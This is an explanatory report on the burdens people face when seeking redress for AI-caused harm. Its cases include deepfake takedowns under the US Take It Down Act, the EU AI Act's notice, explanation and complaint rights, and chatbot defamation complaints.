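# Who bears the burden when people seek redress for AI-caused harm

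## Administrative burden, and whether the idea fits complaints about AI

Redress means putting a harm right, by correction, removal, reversal, compensation or acknowledgement. When an automated decision, AI-generated content or a false statement by an AI system harms someone, that person usually has to find out what happened, work out which organisation can fix it, and ask for redress. This takes time, sometimes money, and often composure. Public administration researchers have studied the same sort of work in welfare offices and their forms since about 2012, and call it administrative burden. If the idea also fits harms from AI, more than a decade of evidence becomes relevant to them.

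Suppose a woman learns that a sexual deepfake of her, a synthetic image made with an AI tool from an ordinary photograph, is circulating on a social media platform. A man loses his job and applies for unemployment benefit, but the state agency's software rejects his application because two records of his earnings disagree. People in their position can use three processes. A complaint tells an organisation or its regulator that something has gone wrong and asks for an answer. An appeal asks the decision-maker, or someone above it, to change a particular decision. A takedown request asks a platform to remove specific content. The woman will probably start with a takedown request and appeal if the platform refuses. The man will start with an appeal and may add a complaint about the software. Both are claimants, and each faces a responsible organisation, meaning the public body or company that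 made, used or hosted what caused the harm and can put it right.

Their legal positions can differ a great deal. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of North Carolina's rules on AI, found that a person shown in a realistic AI-made intimate image can sue there for damages and for an order destroying the image. It found no rule in force that gives someone claiming a state benefit an AI-specific right to learn that the agency used AI, to challenge the AI's role or to have an AI error corrected. That claimant is left with whatever ordinary appeal the programme offers. But both people have to start the process themselves.

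### Three costs

*Administrative Burden* (Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, 2014) gives the standard account of the concept. It adopts an earlier definition, a person's experience of policy implementation as onerous, and divides that experience into three costs people face when dealing with government.

Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a service exists, whether one qualifies and how to apply. The Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-paid American workers through the tax system, shows how large they can be. In surveys that Moynihan and colleagues cite, 43% of eligible people did not know about the credit and 33% wrongly believed they did not qualify. Reminders from the tax authority produced a 41% increase in take-up among people who had not claimed at first.

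Compliance costs are the work of following the rules, such as filling in forms, producing documents and attending interviews. Among Americans outside the federal food assistance programme, SNAP, 40% cited the paperwork and 37% cited difficulty finding time around a job or family. In one study, helping people apply raised the number of applications by almost 80% compared with only telling them that they were eligible. A platform that publishes a clear help page about deepfakes has therefore made its process easier to learn about, but may not have reduced the larger burden of complying with it.

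Psychological costs are the stigma, loss of control and stress that people experience in a process. In a survey of people who probably qualified for food stamps (SNAP's old name) but did not receive them, 27% said they would not apply. Many disliked depending on government handouts or did not want others to see them paying with stamps. Moynihan and colleagues admit that there is less evidence on how this cost affects take-up than there is for the other two. Letters that tried to remove the stigma from the tax credit did not raise claims, and researchers had run hardly any experiments on demeaning treatment, such as drug tests for applicants.

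Moynihan and colleagues use behavioural economics to explain why such modest hurdles stop people. People tend to stay with the status quo, and they avoid a hassle today even when doing so leaves them much worse off later, so a requirement that looks minor to the official who designed it can have a dramatic effect on the person who has to meet it. They also insist that a burden need not be bad administration. Research on red tape, an older, related field, leaves out rules that have a legitimate purpose. Moynihan and colleagues would count the afternoon an applicant spends proving their income as a burden, even if the requirement serves a good purpose.

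### What the organisation does, and what the person goes through

Researchers use the word "burden" inconsistently. Bækgaard and Tankink (2022), in *Administrative Burden: Untangling a Bowl of Conceptual Spaghetti*, complain that scholars sometimes equate burdens with what the state does and at other times with what people experience. The founding work mixes the two. Moynihan and colleagues define burden by experience, but their main case, the history of public health insurance in Wisconsin, classifies changes in procedure, based on documents and interviews with officials, administrators and stakeholders. More recently, in *Administrative Burden as a Mechanism of Inequality in Policy Implementation*, Moynihan described burdens as "rooted in laws, organizational rules, and everyday implementation practices", which emphasizes what the state does.

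The definition of administrative burden affects what an assessment finds. An inspector who looks only at what a platform does might find a reporting form with three fields and pass it. The woman with the deepfake might have to open the image, copy its address and fill in those fields for every copy she finds, and she would call the process gruelling. Asking only about experience is also a problem, because the same form can distress two people to very different degrees, and the organisation can then blame the claimant's temperament. Bækgaard and Tankink recommend a separate term, "state actions", for laws, rules, requirements and the way officials apply them. Their main concern is that confusing these actions with people's experience of them has drawn attention away from how the actions lead to outcomes for individuals.

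Time spent on administrative tasks and the distress they cause have to be measured separately. *Experiences of Administrative Burden in Context* (Baekgaard, Martin and Petersen, 2025) reports a survey of 10,106 people in Denmark, Mexico, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, who were asked how long they had spent on such tasks and how they had felt while doing them. Americans and Mexicans reported considerably more time than the others, yet respondents associated the tasks with more positive than negative feeling, above all in health and care. The survey does not show that burdens are mostly pleasant, because it covered everyday dealings in health, welfare, tax and care work, most of which presumably went as people hoped. Disputed refusals are a small and unrepresentative share of those dealings.

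It makes sense to distinguish the burden on claimants from the organisation's design of the redress process, and to study how the two are linked. The burden consists of the learning, compliance and psychological costs that claimants face. When the design places work or risk on claimants that the organisation could have carried itself, this is best called burden shifting.

Behavioural economists use a rival term, sludge, which has covered companies from the start. Sunstein (2020), in *Sludge Audits*, defines it as "excessive or unjustified frictions" and wants firms, universities and government agencies to audit themselves for it. Shahab and Lades (2024), in *Sludge and transaction costs*, list subscription traps and confusing fine print alongside bureaucratic red tape, and observe that sludge can raise a firm's profits at its customers' expense. Frolov (2026), in *Sludge, transaction benefits,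 and cognitive institutions*, thinks most of this work focuses too much on individual forms or web pages and neglects the rules and institutions behind them. Frolov adds that friction has benefits as well as costs, and that both are unevenly distributed. Reviewers of a complaints process would therefore do well to ask who benefits when it is slow.

*Burdens, Sludge, Ordeals, Red Tape, Oh My!* (Madsen, Mikkelsen and Moynihan, 2020) compares administrative burden with sludge, red tape and ordeal mechanisms, which are hassles that a designer imposes on purpose so that only people with a real need will persist. "Burden" is the better term for AI-caused harm. Sunstein defines sludge as unjustified, so using that term would prejudge the open question of how much checking a platform may do before it deletes something at a stranger's request.

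### What 119 studies support

Halling and Bækgaard (2023), in *Administrative Burden in Citizen-State Interactions*, reviewed 119 articles and working papers written since the field began in 2012. They conclude that the evidence supports the claims that burdens are consequential, distributive and constructed.

"Consequential" means that burdens change what people receive. Take-up of Social Security and Medicare, which cover nearly all older Americans, is close to 100%. Moynihan and colleagues collected estimates that about two-thirds of eligible people received food assistance and 42% to 52% received cash welfare. The gap is only suggestive, because programmes for the poor differ from universal ones in stigma and payment size as well as paperwork. Better evidence comes from natural experiments, in which new demands for proof of income reduced participation among people who still qualified.

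The distributive claim is that the same process burdens some people more than others. Baekgaard and colleagues summarise the research as finding heavier burdens among people who are sick, old, less educated or short of money, but note one study that contradicts this. People who can pay an accountant or a lawyer avoid some of the work. A person with a chronic illness who contests an automated refusal has less energy for it and may have more at stake.

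Calling burdens constructed means that somebody chose them, or at least chose not to remove them. Wisconsin is the classic case. Under Governors Tommy Thompson and Jim Doyle, the state shortened application forms, dropped a test of applicants' assets and at one point enrolled people automatically using data it already held. That automatic enrolment moved the work of proving eligibility from applicants to the state. The changes under Governor Scott Walker included a processing fee for renewals and a longer wait for people who had missed a premium, along with automatic renewal for some groups. Hardly any of this drew public debate, and Moynihan and colleagues call it "hidden politics". They infer intent indirectly, from the match between each governor's stated aims and the changes that followed. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026), drawing on research by Peeters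 and Widlak, adds that some governments tolerate or deliberately keep burdens that reduce take-up.

This evidence comes from a narrow set of studies. Baekgaard and colleagues report from the review that 82% of the empirical studies used data from the United States, Western Europe or Australia, that only three used data from more than one country, and that most concerned social policy. Halling and Bækgaard call for more experiments on how state actions affect what people experience, and for validated measures of the three costs. The review gives good grounds for expecting burdensome procedures to lead people to drop out, but it provides no estimate that could be applied to a platform's reporting form.

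### Does it carry over to redress?

The case for applying all this to AI-caused harm can be set out as an argument:

1. Administrative burden arises wherever a person needs an organisation to act before getting something that the organisation owes, and the organisation sets the procedure for asking.
2. The costs of that procedure fall on the person unless the organisation carries them, and when they rise, some people with valid claims give up.
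3. People who seek redress for AI-caused harm are in this position, whether they face a public body or a company.
4. So costly redress procedures will lose valid claims, will lose more of them among people with fewer resources, and will do so to a degree that depends on design.

The review by Halling and Bækgaard bears on premise 2 for public services, and there are signs that the premise holds for redress too. According to *An AI-Based Approach to Early Reporting and Justice Initiation* (2026), most victims of image-based sexual abuse do not go to the police, and volunteers in an earlier study ran into obstacles when they tried out the process for reporting non-consensual pornography. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025), a survey across several countries, found that embarrassment and helplessness keep people from reporting. The obstacles are recognisably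 compliance costs, and the embarrassment and helplessness are psychological costs. However, both works deal with intimate images in general, not deepfakes specifically, and neither compares an easy procedure with a hard one.

A sceptic would challenge premises 1 and 3. Moynihan and colleagues wrote about citizens and the state, and that setting matters to their theory. A government answers to voters, has a duty to treat people equally, and often deals with people who have nowhere else to go. A company's customers can leave. On this view, friction at a firm is poor service, and the firm will lose business to competitors because of it.

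That picture fits a restaurant better than an insurer or a platform. A patient whose insurer refuses to pay for treatment cannot switch insurers for that claim. The woman with the deepfake may never have opened an account on the platform that shows it, so she may have no business to take elsewhere. Like the man at the benefits agency, each depends on one organisation for something no competitor can supply.

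Moynihan, one of the theory's founders, applies it to private firms in *About Time*, a commentary on the Biden administration's 2024 campaign against corporate hassle. The commentary argues that markets have not fixed the problem because firms have strong incentives to waste customers' time. It quotes a White House fact sheet alleging that companies "often deliberately design their business processes to be time-consuming" so that people give up on refunds. The fact sheet is political advocacy and does not prove intent in any particular firm. The commentary's legal points are stronger. American health insurers must already run internal claims and appeals processes under the Affordable Care Act and meet deadlines for disclosure and payment under the No Surprises Act. More than half of the people on Medicare now get it through private plans, so the line between public and private services falls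 within a single programme. As part of the 2024 campaign, the administration also pressed insurers to make sure that algorithms do not wrongly deny necessary care.

Platforms are moving the same way. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) surveys responses to AI-made intimate images, including the United States' Take It Down Act, which became law in 2025 and requires platforms to run an expedited removal procedure. When a statute gives people a claim against a company and leaves the company to run the process, the company closely resembles a benefits office.

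The idea of administrative burden fits less well when it is unclear what a person is owed. When a food assistance office loses an eligible applicant, everyone can agree that something has failed, because a statute defines who is eligible. A man about whom a chatbot invents a criminal record still bears the burden of complaining, but he may have no settled right to a correction, depending on where he lives and what he can show. Nobody can say how many valid claims a process loses until somebody has decided which claims are valid. For the harms with the least law, the idea therefore describes the work of complaining well but is a poor measure of how many valid claims are lost.

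Another objection accepts that companies can impose burdens but denies that seeking redress resembles taking up a benefit. A benefits applicant wants access to something new, while a claimant wants a wrong repaired. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) separates four things that usually share one name: recourse halts the harm, repair returns the person to their earlier state, reparation compensates them, and prevention stops the harm before it occurs. A benefits office has mostly finished once it approves an application, but a platform that removes a deepfake has halted one source of harm without repairing or compensating for anything.

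Part of the answer is that burden research has never been limited to first applications. Holler, Tarshish and Kaplan (2024), in *That's where the hunt for the correction begins*, study administrative errors as a source of burden, and a Leiden University summary of research on complexity in public programmes similarly treats errors that affect service recipients as a burden in themselves. *Complexity, errors, and administrative burdens* covers software too. Using data from American unemployment insurance, it finds that automation improves accuracy in simpler programmes and can increase errors in more complex ones. The man with the mismatched earnings records is therefore the kind of case the field has traditionally studied, since he will use the same form to seek the benefit and to get a mistake corrected.

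The three costs also accurately describe the process of seeking repair. Whatever remedy a claimant wants, she must first learn of the harm, follow a procedure and put up with it. But the three costs don't cover the quality of the outcome. Take-up is a reasonable measure of success for a benefit, because people who complete the process receive the money. A redress process could bring every claimant to the end and leave most of them with a deleted link and no apology. Any count of completed claims should therefore be reported with a count of harms actually put right.

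With those two reservations, the concept of administrative burden applies to complaints about AI, but the published magnitudes do not. There are also reasons to think redress is the harder case of the two.

### Why redress may be harder than applying for a benefit

The person seeking redress did not choose to be in this position. Someone who finds the food stamp office humiliating can stay away and go without the benefit, as 27% of the likely eligible people in the survey above intended to do. The woman with the deepfake has no such option, because staying away leaves the image where it is. Moynihan and colleagues hold that people have a basic need for control over their own actions, and that the more forcefully a process directs them, the more of that control they lose. A process forced on the claimant by someone else's misconduct should therefore be a heavier burden than an application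 she decided to make, even when the forms are equally long. The contrast is weaker for the man, who chose to apply but did not choose the software. Many dealings with the state, such as paying taxes, are also involuntary.

An agency deciding a first application has no earlier conduct of its own to defend, but an agency hearing an appeal does, and so does a platform considering a takedown request, because it has been showing the content to people. The conflict of interest is greater when the platform also supplies the tool that made the content, because a person who reports it is asking the company to rule against its own product. This happens on the social network X, where users have asked the built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), which examines synthetic intimate images on X, cites a Bloomberg report from the same year that Grok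 was producing thousands of such images an hour.

*My body is not your Porn* (2026) describes a 2018 police investigation in South Korea into "webhards", file-sharing sites that carried intimate images shared without consent, and "digital undertakers", firms that victims paid to delete the images. The same people often owned both, so the undertakers could ignore new uploads of material they had already deleted and then charge the victim again. This was an extreme case involving a criminal cartel, and ordinary platforms do not charge people for removal, but it shows how the incentive can work when nothing restrains it.

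Less dramatic conduct is easier to find. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, analysed 43 cases in which people or groups had contested an AI system through complaints, appeals, lawsuits or campaigns. The organisations variously denied responsibility, played down the harm, restricted the means of contesting it, defended the algorithm, avoided scrutiny, and offered concessions or played for time. Pi and colleagues chose well-documented, high-profile cases for variety, so the study shows how organisations respond but not how common each response is. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that a second look must be impartial, and warns that appeals without one teach people to see the process as a performance. Public agencies that review their own refusals have this problem as much as companies do.

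Delay is the last difference, and probably the most serious one for intimate images. Waiting also hurts benefit applicants, sometimes badly, when the rent depends on the payment, but an agency that reverses a refusal can pay the arrears. A late takedown cannot make up for the delay in this way, because anyone can copy the image while it is up, and removing it from the first site does not remove the copies. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* makes redress depend partly on whether the remedy is still physically, technically and legally possible, which quickly becomes less likely as an image spreads. Burden research ordinarily counts waiting as a burden of the process. For the woman in the example, a week's wait is also a week of further harm that a decision in her favour cannot undo. That week begins when somebody posts the image, and she can do nothing until she knows that it exists.

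## Learning costs: finding out what happened, who is responsible and where to complain

Learning costs begin before a claimant sees any form. The woman with the deepfake has to find out that the image exists, and the man whose benefit claim failed has to find out that software played a part. In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (1980), the sociologists of law William Felstiner, Richard Abel and Austin Sarat divided this early stage of a dispute into naming, blaming and claiming. Naming is recognising that an experience has been harmful, blaming is holding another person or an organisation at fault for it, and claiming is taking the grievance to that party and asking for a remedy.

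People drop out at every step, and mostly nobody notices, because courts and regulators count only those who make a claim. In Felstiner, Abel and Sarat's example, people could claim for asbestosis only once shipyard workers stopped regarding breathlessness as a normal result of installing insulation. With AI-caused harm, the steps correspond to what a claimant has to learn: what happened, who is responsible and where to complain.

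### Naming: whether a machine took part

The man knows from his refusal letter that he has lost something, but he may not know that software compared two records of his earnings and stopped his claim because they disagreed. If he thinks an official judged his earnings too low, he will spend his appeal arguing about the amount instead of showing which record was wrong.

North Carolina has published a lot about AI, but little that benefits claimants can use. *Between Niti and Nyaya* examined 49 AI governance documents from 19 states, 31 of them from North Carolina, as in force on 8 September 2026, and drew on interviews with nine members of the state's AI Leadership Council. The state's Responsible Use Framework directs agencies to notify people whom their AI may affect, but disclaims any right that a person could enforce against the state. An agency that sends no notice therefore breaks an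 internal rule that the claimant cannot enforce. The missing right to notice is one of three gaps the study found for benefits claimants, along with challenge and correction.

Some of this may change. In its July 2026 roadmap, the state recommended, but did not require, telling benefits claimants about AI by March 2027 and leaving the final decision to a person. Claimants can still appeal through a county hearing, a state hearing and then the courts, and those who appeal can read their case file. But according to the study, a person who does not know that AI was involved has little reason to raise its role.

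The study shows that a right is missing but not how many people lose out as a result, since the researchers interviewed council members and no residents. They also caution that laws outside the documents they reviewed may change the legal position. In 2024 the US federal government told its agencies to give people notice of AI and a way to opt out. It dropped both requirements in April 2025 but kept those for appeals and inventories of AI systems. Colorado's new law, in effect from January 2027, gives consumers notice, correction and human review, but only the attorney general can enforce it.

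Nobody notifies a person whom a chatbot defames. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, found out that ChatGPT described him as the murderer of two of his children only because he happened to ask it who he was, according to the complaint that the privacy group noyb filed for him in March 2025. A chatbot writes its answer for one user, so the person it describes has no published page to come across and cannot tell who else has received the same story.

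### What European law requires, and from when

The European Union's AI Act goes further on paper. It places duties on "deployers", the organisations that use an AI system, and is strictest about the "high-risk" uses listed in its Annex III, which include recruitment, education and access to essential services. Three of its articles deal directly with learning costs. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets them out. The table shows them as amended by the Digital Omnibus of July 2026.

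| Provision | What it offers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 26(11) | The deployer must tell people that it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Article 85 | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act may complain to a market surveillance authority, the regulator that polices AI systems | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
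| Article 86 | A person whom a decision seriously affects may obtain an explanation from the deployer | Applies since 2 August 2026, but its reach is open to dispute |

The final text published by the Council of the EU (2026) moves the rules on high-risk systems, including Article 26, to December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. It leaves Articles 85 and 86 on the general timetable, under which the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026).

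Europeans may already ask for an explanation of a system, but for another year nobody has to tell them about it. Until then, they also cannot complain to a regulator about a missing notice under Article 26, because a deployer that gives no notice is not yet breaking that rule.

It is also unclear whether Article 86 covers any decisions yet. It applies to decisions based on "a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", but the provisions that classify those systems as high-risk are among the ones postponed. A deployer could therefore argue that no system has that status yet. A claimant could reply that the list itself is part of the Act and that legislators chose to leave the date for Article 86 unchanged when they rewrote the timetable. The claimant's reading fits the purpose of the article better, but the wording does not settle the question, and someone who has received a refusal letter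 should not have to resolve it.

For high-risk systems in use before the postponed rules start, the amended Article 111 applies the Act to operators only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities' systems have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. If the man lived in Europe and his agency had bought its software in 2024, he might not get a notice until then.

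The Act also overlaps with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which already gives people a right to information about decisions that a machine makes alone. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not provide the same right elsewhere. According to a commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the new right will probably have limited practical effect, partly because the GDPR right overshadows it and partly because it covers only high-risk systems. To know which right to use, a claimant needs to know whether a human took part in the decision, which is what she is trying to find out.

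Official advice goes out of date quickly under these conditions. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer manual from Austria's social ministry (Sozialministerium), gave 2 August 2026 as the start of the right to an explanation. That date has not changed, but a reader who relies on it now may still have to argue about whether the right covers the system in question.

### Blaming: who made it, who used it, who can fix it

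Suppose the man does learn that software stopped his claim. The agency ran it, but a contractor may have built it, another firm may have supplied the earnings data, and a third may host the system. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, call such networks AI supply chains and distinguish suppliers of computing power, data and models from the intermediaries that adapt models and the firms that offer products to the public. One company can fill several of these roles, and users and consumers usually see little of the chain behind a product.

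Hopkins and colleagues treat dispersed responsibility as a harm that AI supply chains themselves introduce. Participants often disclose little about whose components they depend on. One system's output may become another's input or training data, and because different inputs can lead to the same output, an investigator cannot always trace an error to its source. Hopkins and colleagues draw these conclusions from an analysis of roles and market structures, with a stylised healthcare example, and do not measure how often claimants go to the wrong organisation.

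Article 86 is well designed on this point. It entitles the affected person to an explanation from the deployer, whoever built the system, and the deployer is usually the only organisation named on the letter. This shifts some of the work of tracing responsibility from the person to the deployer. It will help less where the deployer has bought a product it does not understand, since it cannot pass on an explanation that its supplier never gave it.

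With a deepfake, the person at fault is usually different from the party able to help. The man who typed the prompt is most at fault, but he may be anonymous. The company behind the image tool could stop it from producing more such images, the platform can delete the post, and a search engine can remove the link from its results. A woman who wants the image gone quickly should start with the platform, but this isn't obvious from her situation. People who start with the police or the toolmaker can lose days while the image spreads.

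It should be easier to find out who is responsible for a chatbot's false statements, because one company often makes the model, runs the product and answers to the public. But identifying the company may not be enough to get a statement corrected. In April 2024, noyb filed a complaint after ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for an unnamed public figure, who had asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date. According to noyb, OpenAI answered that it could not correct the information. It could block answers to prompts containing the person's name, but only by blocking everything else about the person too.

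Noyb took the case to the Austrian data protection authority, which passed it to its Irish counterpart in September 2024. In March 2025, almost a year after noyb had filed, the Irish authority was still handling it. The claimant had found the right company immediately, but learned only later that the company offered suppression instead of correction and that a different regulator from the one that received the complaint would deal with it.

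This is one case, told mainly by the claimant's side, and a wrong birthday is a mild harm. Chatbots have also changed since then. OpenAI responded to Holmen's complaint by saying that ChatGPT had since gained online search, which it said improved accuracy. But a better answer today does not show that the error has been corrected, because the person cannot check what the model would produce without search.

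### Claiming: finding the right form

The US Take It Down Act requires platforms to give victims of non-consensual intimate images (NCII), whether real or AI-generated, a clear way to report them. The Act's removal rules took full effect on 19 May 2026, and platforms must remove verified material within 48 hours of a report. Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, checked the reporting routes of 16 apps and platforms three times between 12 and 19 May.

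Indicator found some kind of reporting mechanism for AI-generated images on every platform it checked except Apple's App Store. That is a good result for legal compliance, though several companies seem to have added or announced routes at the last minute. But the routes are hard to predict. On Bluesky, a user has to choose "Adult content" before an option for deepfakes appears. Tinder puts its option under a general safety or privacy concern. Indicator found no dedicated option in TikTok's app, although TikTok has an online form that covers sexual deepfakes. Snap's reporting menus offered nothing specific to deepfakes, so a victim would have to guess that leaked nudes or general sexual content was the nearest match.

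The victim may not have an account. Indicator found no reporting link that a logged-out person could use for five of the 16, although two of the five told it that such a route would open on 19 May. Bluesky's route required a profile, so a woman whose former partner posts a deepfake there would have to join the service before she could ask for the image to be removed.

Inconsistent labels also make it harder for victims to know where to report. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, counted 31 terms for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) across eight platforms. Indicator's review found that Reddit puts deepfakes under "fake" pornography in the same menu as real images, Twitch's menu mentions only non-consensual exploitative images, and Tumblr's has an option for non-consensual intimate imagery that does not mention AI. A victim of a deepfake who reads "intimate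 images shared without consent" may reasonably conclude that it does not cover her, because she never took the photograph and nobody shared an image of her real body.

Rachel Keels, a Cornell Tech student, found that advertisements for paid removal services, some of which do not specialise in these images, can push the platforms' free forms down the page of search results. A victim who clicks on the first result may pay for something the law requires the platform to do for free.

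Indicator's reviewers knew which option they were looking for and had time to look, so their success rate is close to a best case. RMIT's *Digital harms victims rarely report abuse and harassment* (2025), a wider Australian study, points to the same weakness in general abuse reporting. Its researchers went through the reporting screens of 28 heavily used platforms and found no links to the relevant policy, no offers of support, no explanation of how the platform decides and no space for people to describe what had happened. They partly blame poor design for low reporting rates. Inspecting screens cannot prove that, because people also stay silent for reasons that a better menu would not address, but any platform could add the missing links and explanations.

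The right regulator can be just as hard to find. A person who wants to use Article 85 has to identify the "relevant" market surveillance authority, and governments had until 2 August 2025 to appoint theirs. By 17 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, nine of the 27 member states had clearly designated the authorities they needed, 12 had done so in part or had proposals pending, and six had appointed nobody. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, a page that invites individuals to complain, listed contact points for only eight countries, three of them provisional. Yet *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, counts about 2,000 bodies with powers under the Act, including a Greek recycling agency, because existing product regulators also qualify. A claimant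 can therefore face many authorities without knowing which one to write to.

Sources also contradict each other about individual countries. The Future of Life Institute recorded that a Danish law had named the Agency for Digital Government as coordinating authority from August 2025. A year later, the Danish newspaper B.T. reported in *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) that Denmark had not yet designated a supervisor and had no complaint route. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority does have a form, but on 10 August 2026 its *MDIA Regulatory Complaints Form* still carried a note that the AI Act's complaint provision did not yet apply, although it had applied since 2 August.

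The Commission's AI Office takes complaints directly about the systems it supervises, which include AI embedded in the largest online platforms and search engines. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* lists complaints it does not accept, such as those about other EU laws or national laws, so a claimant has to work out which law covers her grievance before she files it. The AI Office may refer a complaint to the national authority, according to PPC Land's trade-press report *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. A duty to refer would be better, since a claimant who picks the wrong office could then rely on the regulator to correct the mistake.

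### Would better information be enough?

Most of these problems seem to have simple fixes. An agency could add a sentence about software to its refusal letters, platforms could agree on one term for NCII, and the Commission could publish a complete list of addresses. These changes are worth making, and research on administrative burden gives some reason to expect results, since reminders raised claims for the American tax credit. With food assistance, however, practical help with applying achieved far more than information alone.

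Notices work only when someone knows whom to notify. A benefits agency knows whom it has refused, but nobody has a list of the people whom a chatbot has slandered or whose faces appear in deepfakes. European law now requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI and deepfakes to carry a label, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The label protects viewers from being fooled, but it does not notify the woman in the picture, and a sexual image of her can humiliate her even when everyone who sees it knows that it is fake.

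Since 2 December 2026, another change to the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material, the Future of Privacy Forum reports. This gives her grounds to complain about the tool as well as the post, but it does not get the post removed any faster.

BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an explanation must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. Article 86 requires less. The deployer has to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, but does not have to explain how to appeal, hand over the data it used or reconsider the case. If the agency tells the man that its software found two conflicting records for the same quarter, he knows what to send, but he still has to find the evidence he needs to win. If it tells him only that an automated tool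 supported the assessment of his eligibility, he still doesn't know what to send, though the agency may believe that it has complied.

Article 85 is even weaker as a personal remedy. It requires the authority to take complaints into account in its market surveillance and handle them under its own procedures, but does not entitle the complainant to a ruling on her own case. The Commission rightly describes individual complaints as essential to enforcing the Act, but a claimant can find the right authority, file a sound complaint and improve the regulator's work without obtaining redress herself.

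Public information about AI might even reduce the pressure for remedies. *Between Niti and Nyaya* calls this risk "legitimacy before protection". A legislature that sees inventories and a published roadmap may treat the matter as dealt with before anyone has a binding way to challenge a decision. The paper presents this as a hypothesis to test and does not claim that it has happened in North Carolina. It also suggests asking of any new AI policy where a person can complain and who has the authority to correct the result. A notice that gave the man this information would save him a good deal of searching, while one that disclosed only the use of AI would help him little.

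## Compliance costs: the work of getting a deepfake taken down

Once the woman with the deepfake has found the image and the right form, she still has to request the takedown, often more than once. This work is the compliance cost of redress. Takedowns of intimate images in the United States are a good test of how much of this work a law can spare the claimant, because the Take It Down Act has governed them since May 2026.

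### What the Take It Down Act requires

Section 3 of the US *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) requires every "covered platform" to run a process through which people can report intimate images of themselves published without their consent. The Act covers platforms that serve the public and mainly provide a forum for their users' content, such as social networks, messaging apps and video sites. It also covers sites whose regular business includes hosting or publishing such images, whoever supplies them. It excludes internet access providers, email, and sites that mainly publish material they choose themselves, such as online newspapers with reader comments.

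The position of companies that make image tools is less certain. *Mapping the Burden*, a Harvard paper by Harlan, Jo and Crockett on how platforms handle reports of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), points out that a company whose tool generates such images may not host user content. A woman depicted in one may therefore be able to use a removal process at the site that shows it but have no such process at the company whose software made it.

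A valid request must be in writing and contain four things:

1. the signature, on paper or electronic, of the person in the image or of somebody she has authorised;
2. an identification of the image, with enough information for the platform to locate it;
3. a brief statement that she believes in good faith that the image is not consensual, with any relevant information that would help the platform to determine this;
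4. contact details.

The list does not include an identity document, a police report or a lawyer's letter. A request about one image on one site could fit in a short email, and a friend or a charity could send it for her.

A platform that receives a valid request must remove the image as soon as possible and within 48 hours. Within that time, it must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove "any known identical copies". The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, enforces these duties, and its guidance for businesses lists a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation. The Act also shields platforms from claims over material they remove in good faith. Some critics expect this protection to lead platforms to remove more than they should.

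The 48-hour deadline runs from a *valid* request, so it may not start if the claimant leaves out the post's address. Platforms must also make "reasonable efforts" to remove copies, but it is unclear what that means, according to *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a briefing for companies by the law firm Orrick. The FTC reads the duty strictly, telling platforms that they must find the copies and that the person who made the request does not need to report them. If that reading holds, it spares claimants a good deal of work, but only for identical copies on the same platform.

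### One request, step by step

Between February and May 2026, Harlan and colleagues went through the reporting process on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, X and Google Search. They used the walkthrough method, in which researchers move through an app screen by screen, as a user would, and record the wording, steps and choices. They acknowledge that a simulated report cannot reproduce the urgency or trauma of a real one, and they did not time the process. They did most of the work before the removal rules took effect on 19 May, so some platforms may have improved since. One of the three researchers, Cailin Crockett, consults for companies in the industry and for StopNCII, a service the paper recommends.

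A platform's duties under the Act begin when it receives a request, so the woman first has to find the image at least once on every platform that carries it. Harlan and colleagues warn that the engagement signals from searching can push the image up in search results and recommendations. A violent partner who has put spyware on her phone may also see what she is looking for.

She then has to decide how to report. All seven platforms had at least one route that did not require an account, a better result than Indicator found among its wider group of 16. Several still encourage people to log in. Google prompts users to sign in "for faster, more accurate help", Snapchat warns that leaving out a username may limit its investigation, and Reddit prefers reports from logged-in users. There is a practical reason for this, since platforms can more easily ask logged-in users follow-up questions. But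 to be sure of the better service, a woman without an account must accept the terms of the company showing the image and give it her personal data.

Several platforms also have more than one reporting route, usually a general menu inside the app and a specialised form outside it. Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat do not explain whether one route is faster or leads to different reviewers. Snapchat asks people to use both, which means filing two reports. TikTok directs reports about adults through the app's menu, but its online form also covers deepfakes, so the woman could reasonably use either.

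Most platforms make a victim choose a single category when she reports a deepfake in the app. Facebook and Instagram put NCII under bullying or adult content, and TikTok puts it under violence or sexual content. Reddit does better, with NCII and the Act itself among its top-level categories. Deepfakes often come with other abuse, such as a threat or the victim's home address, which she may need to report separately.

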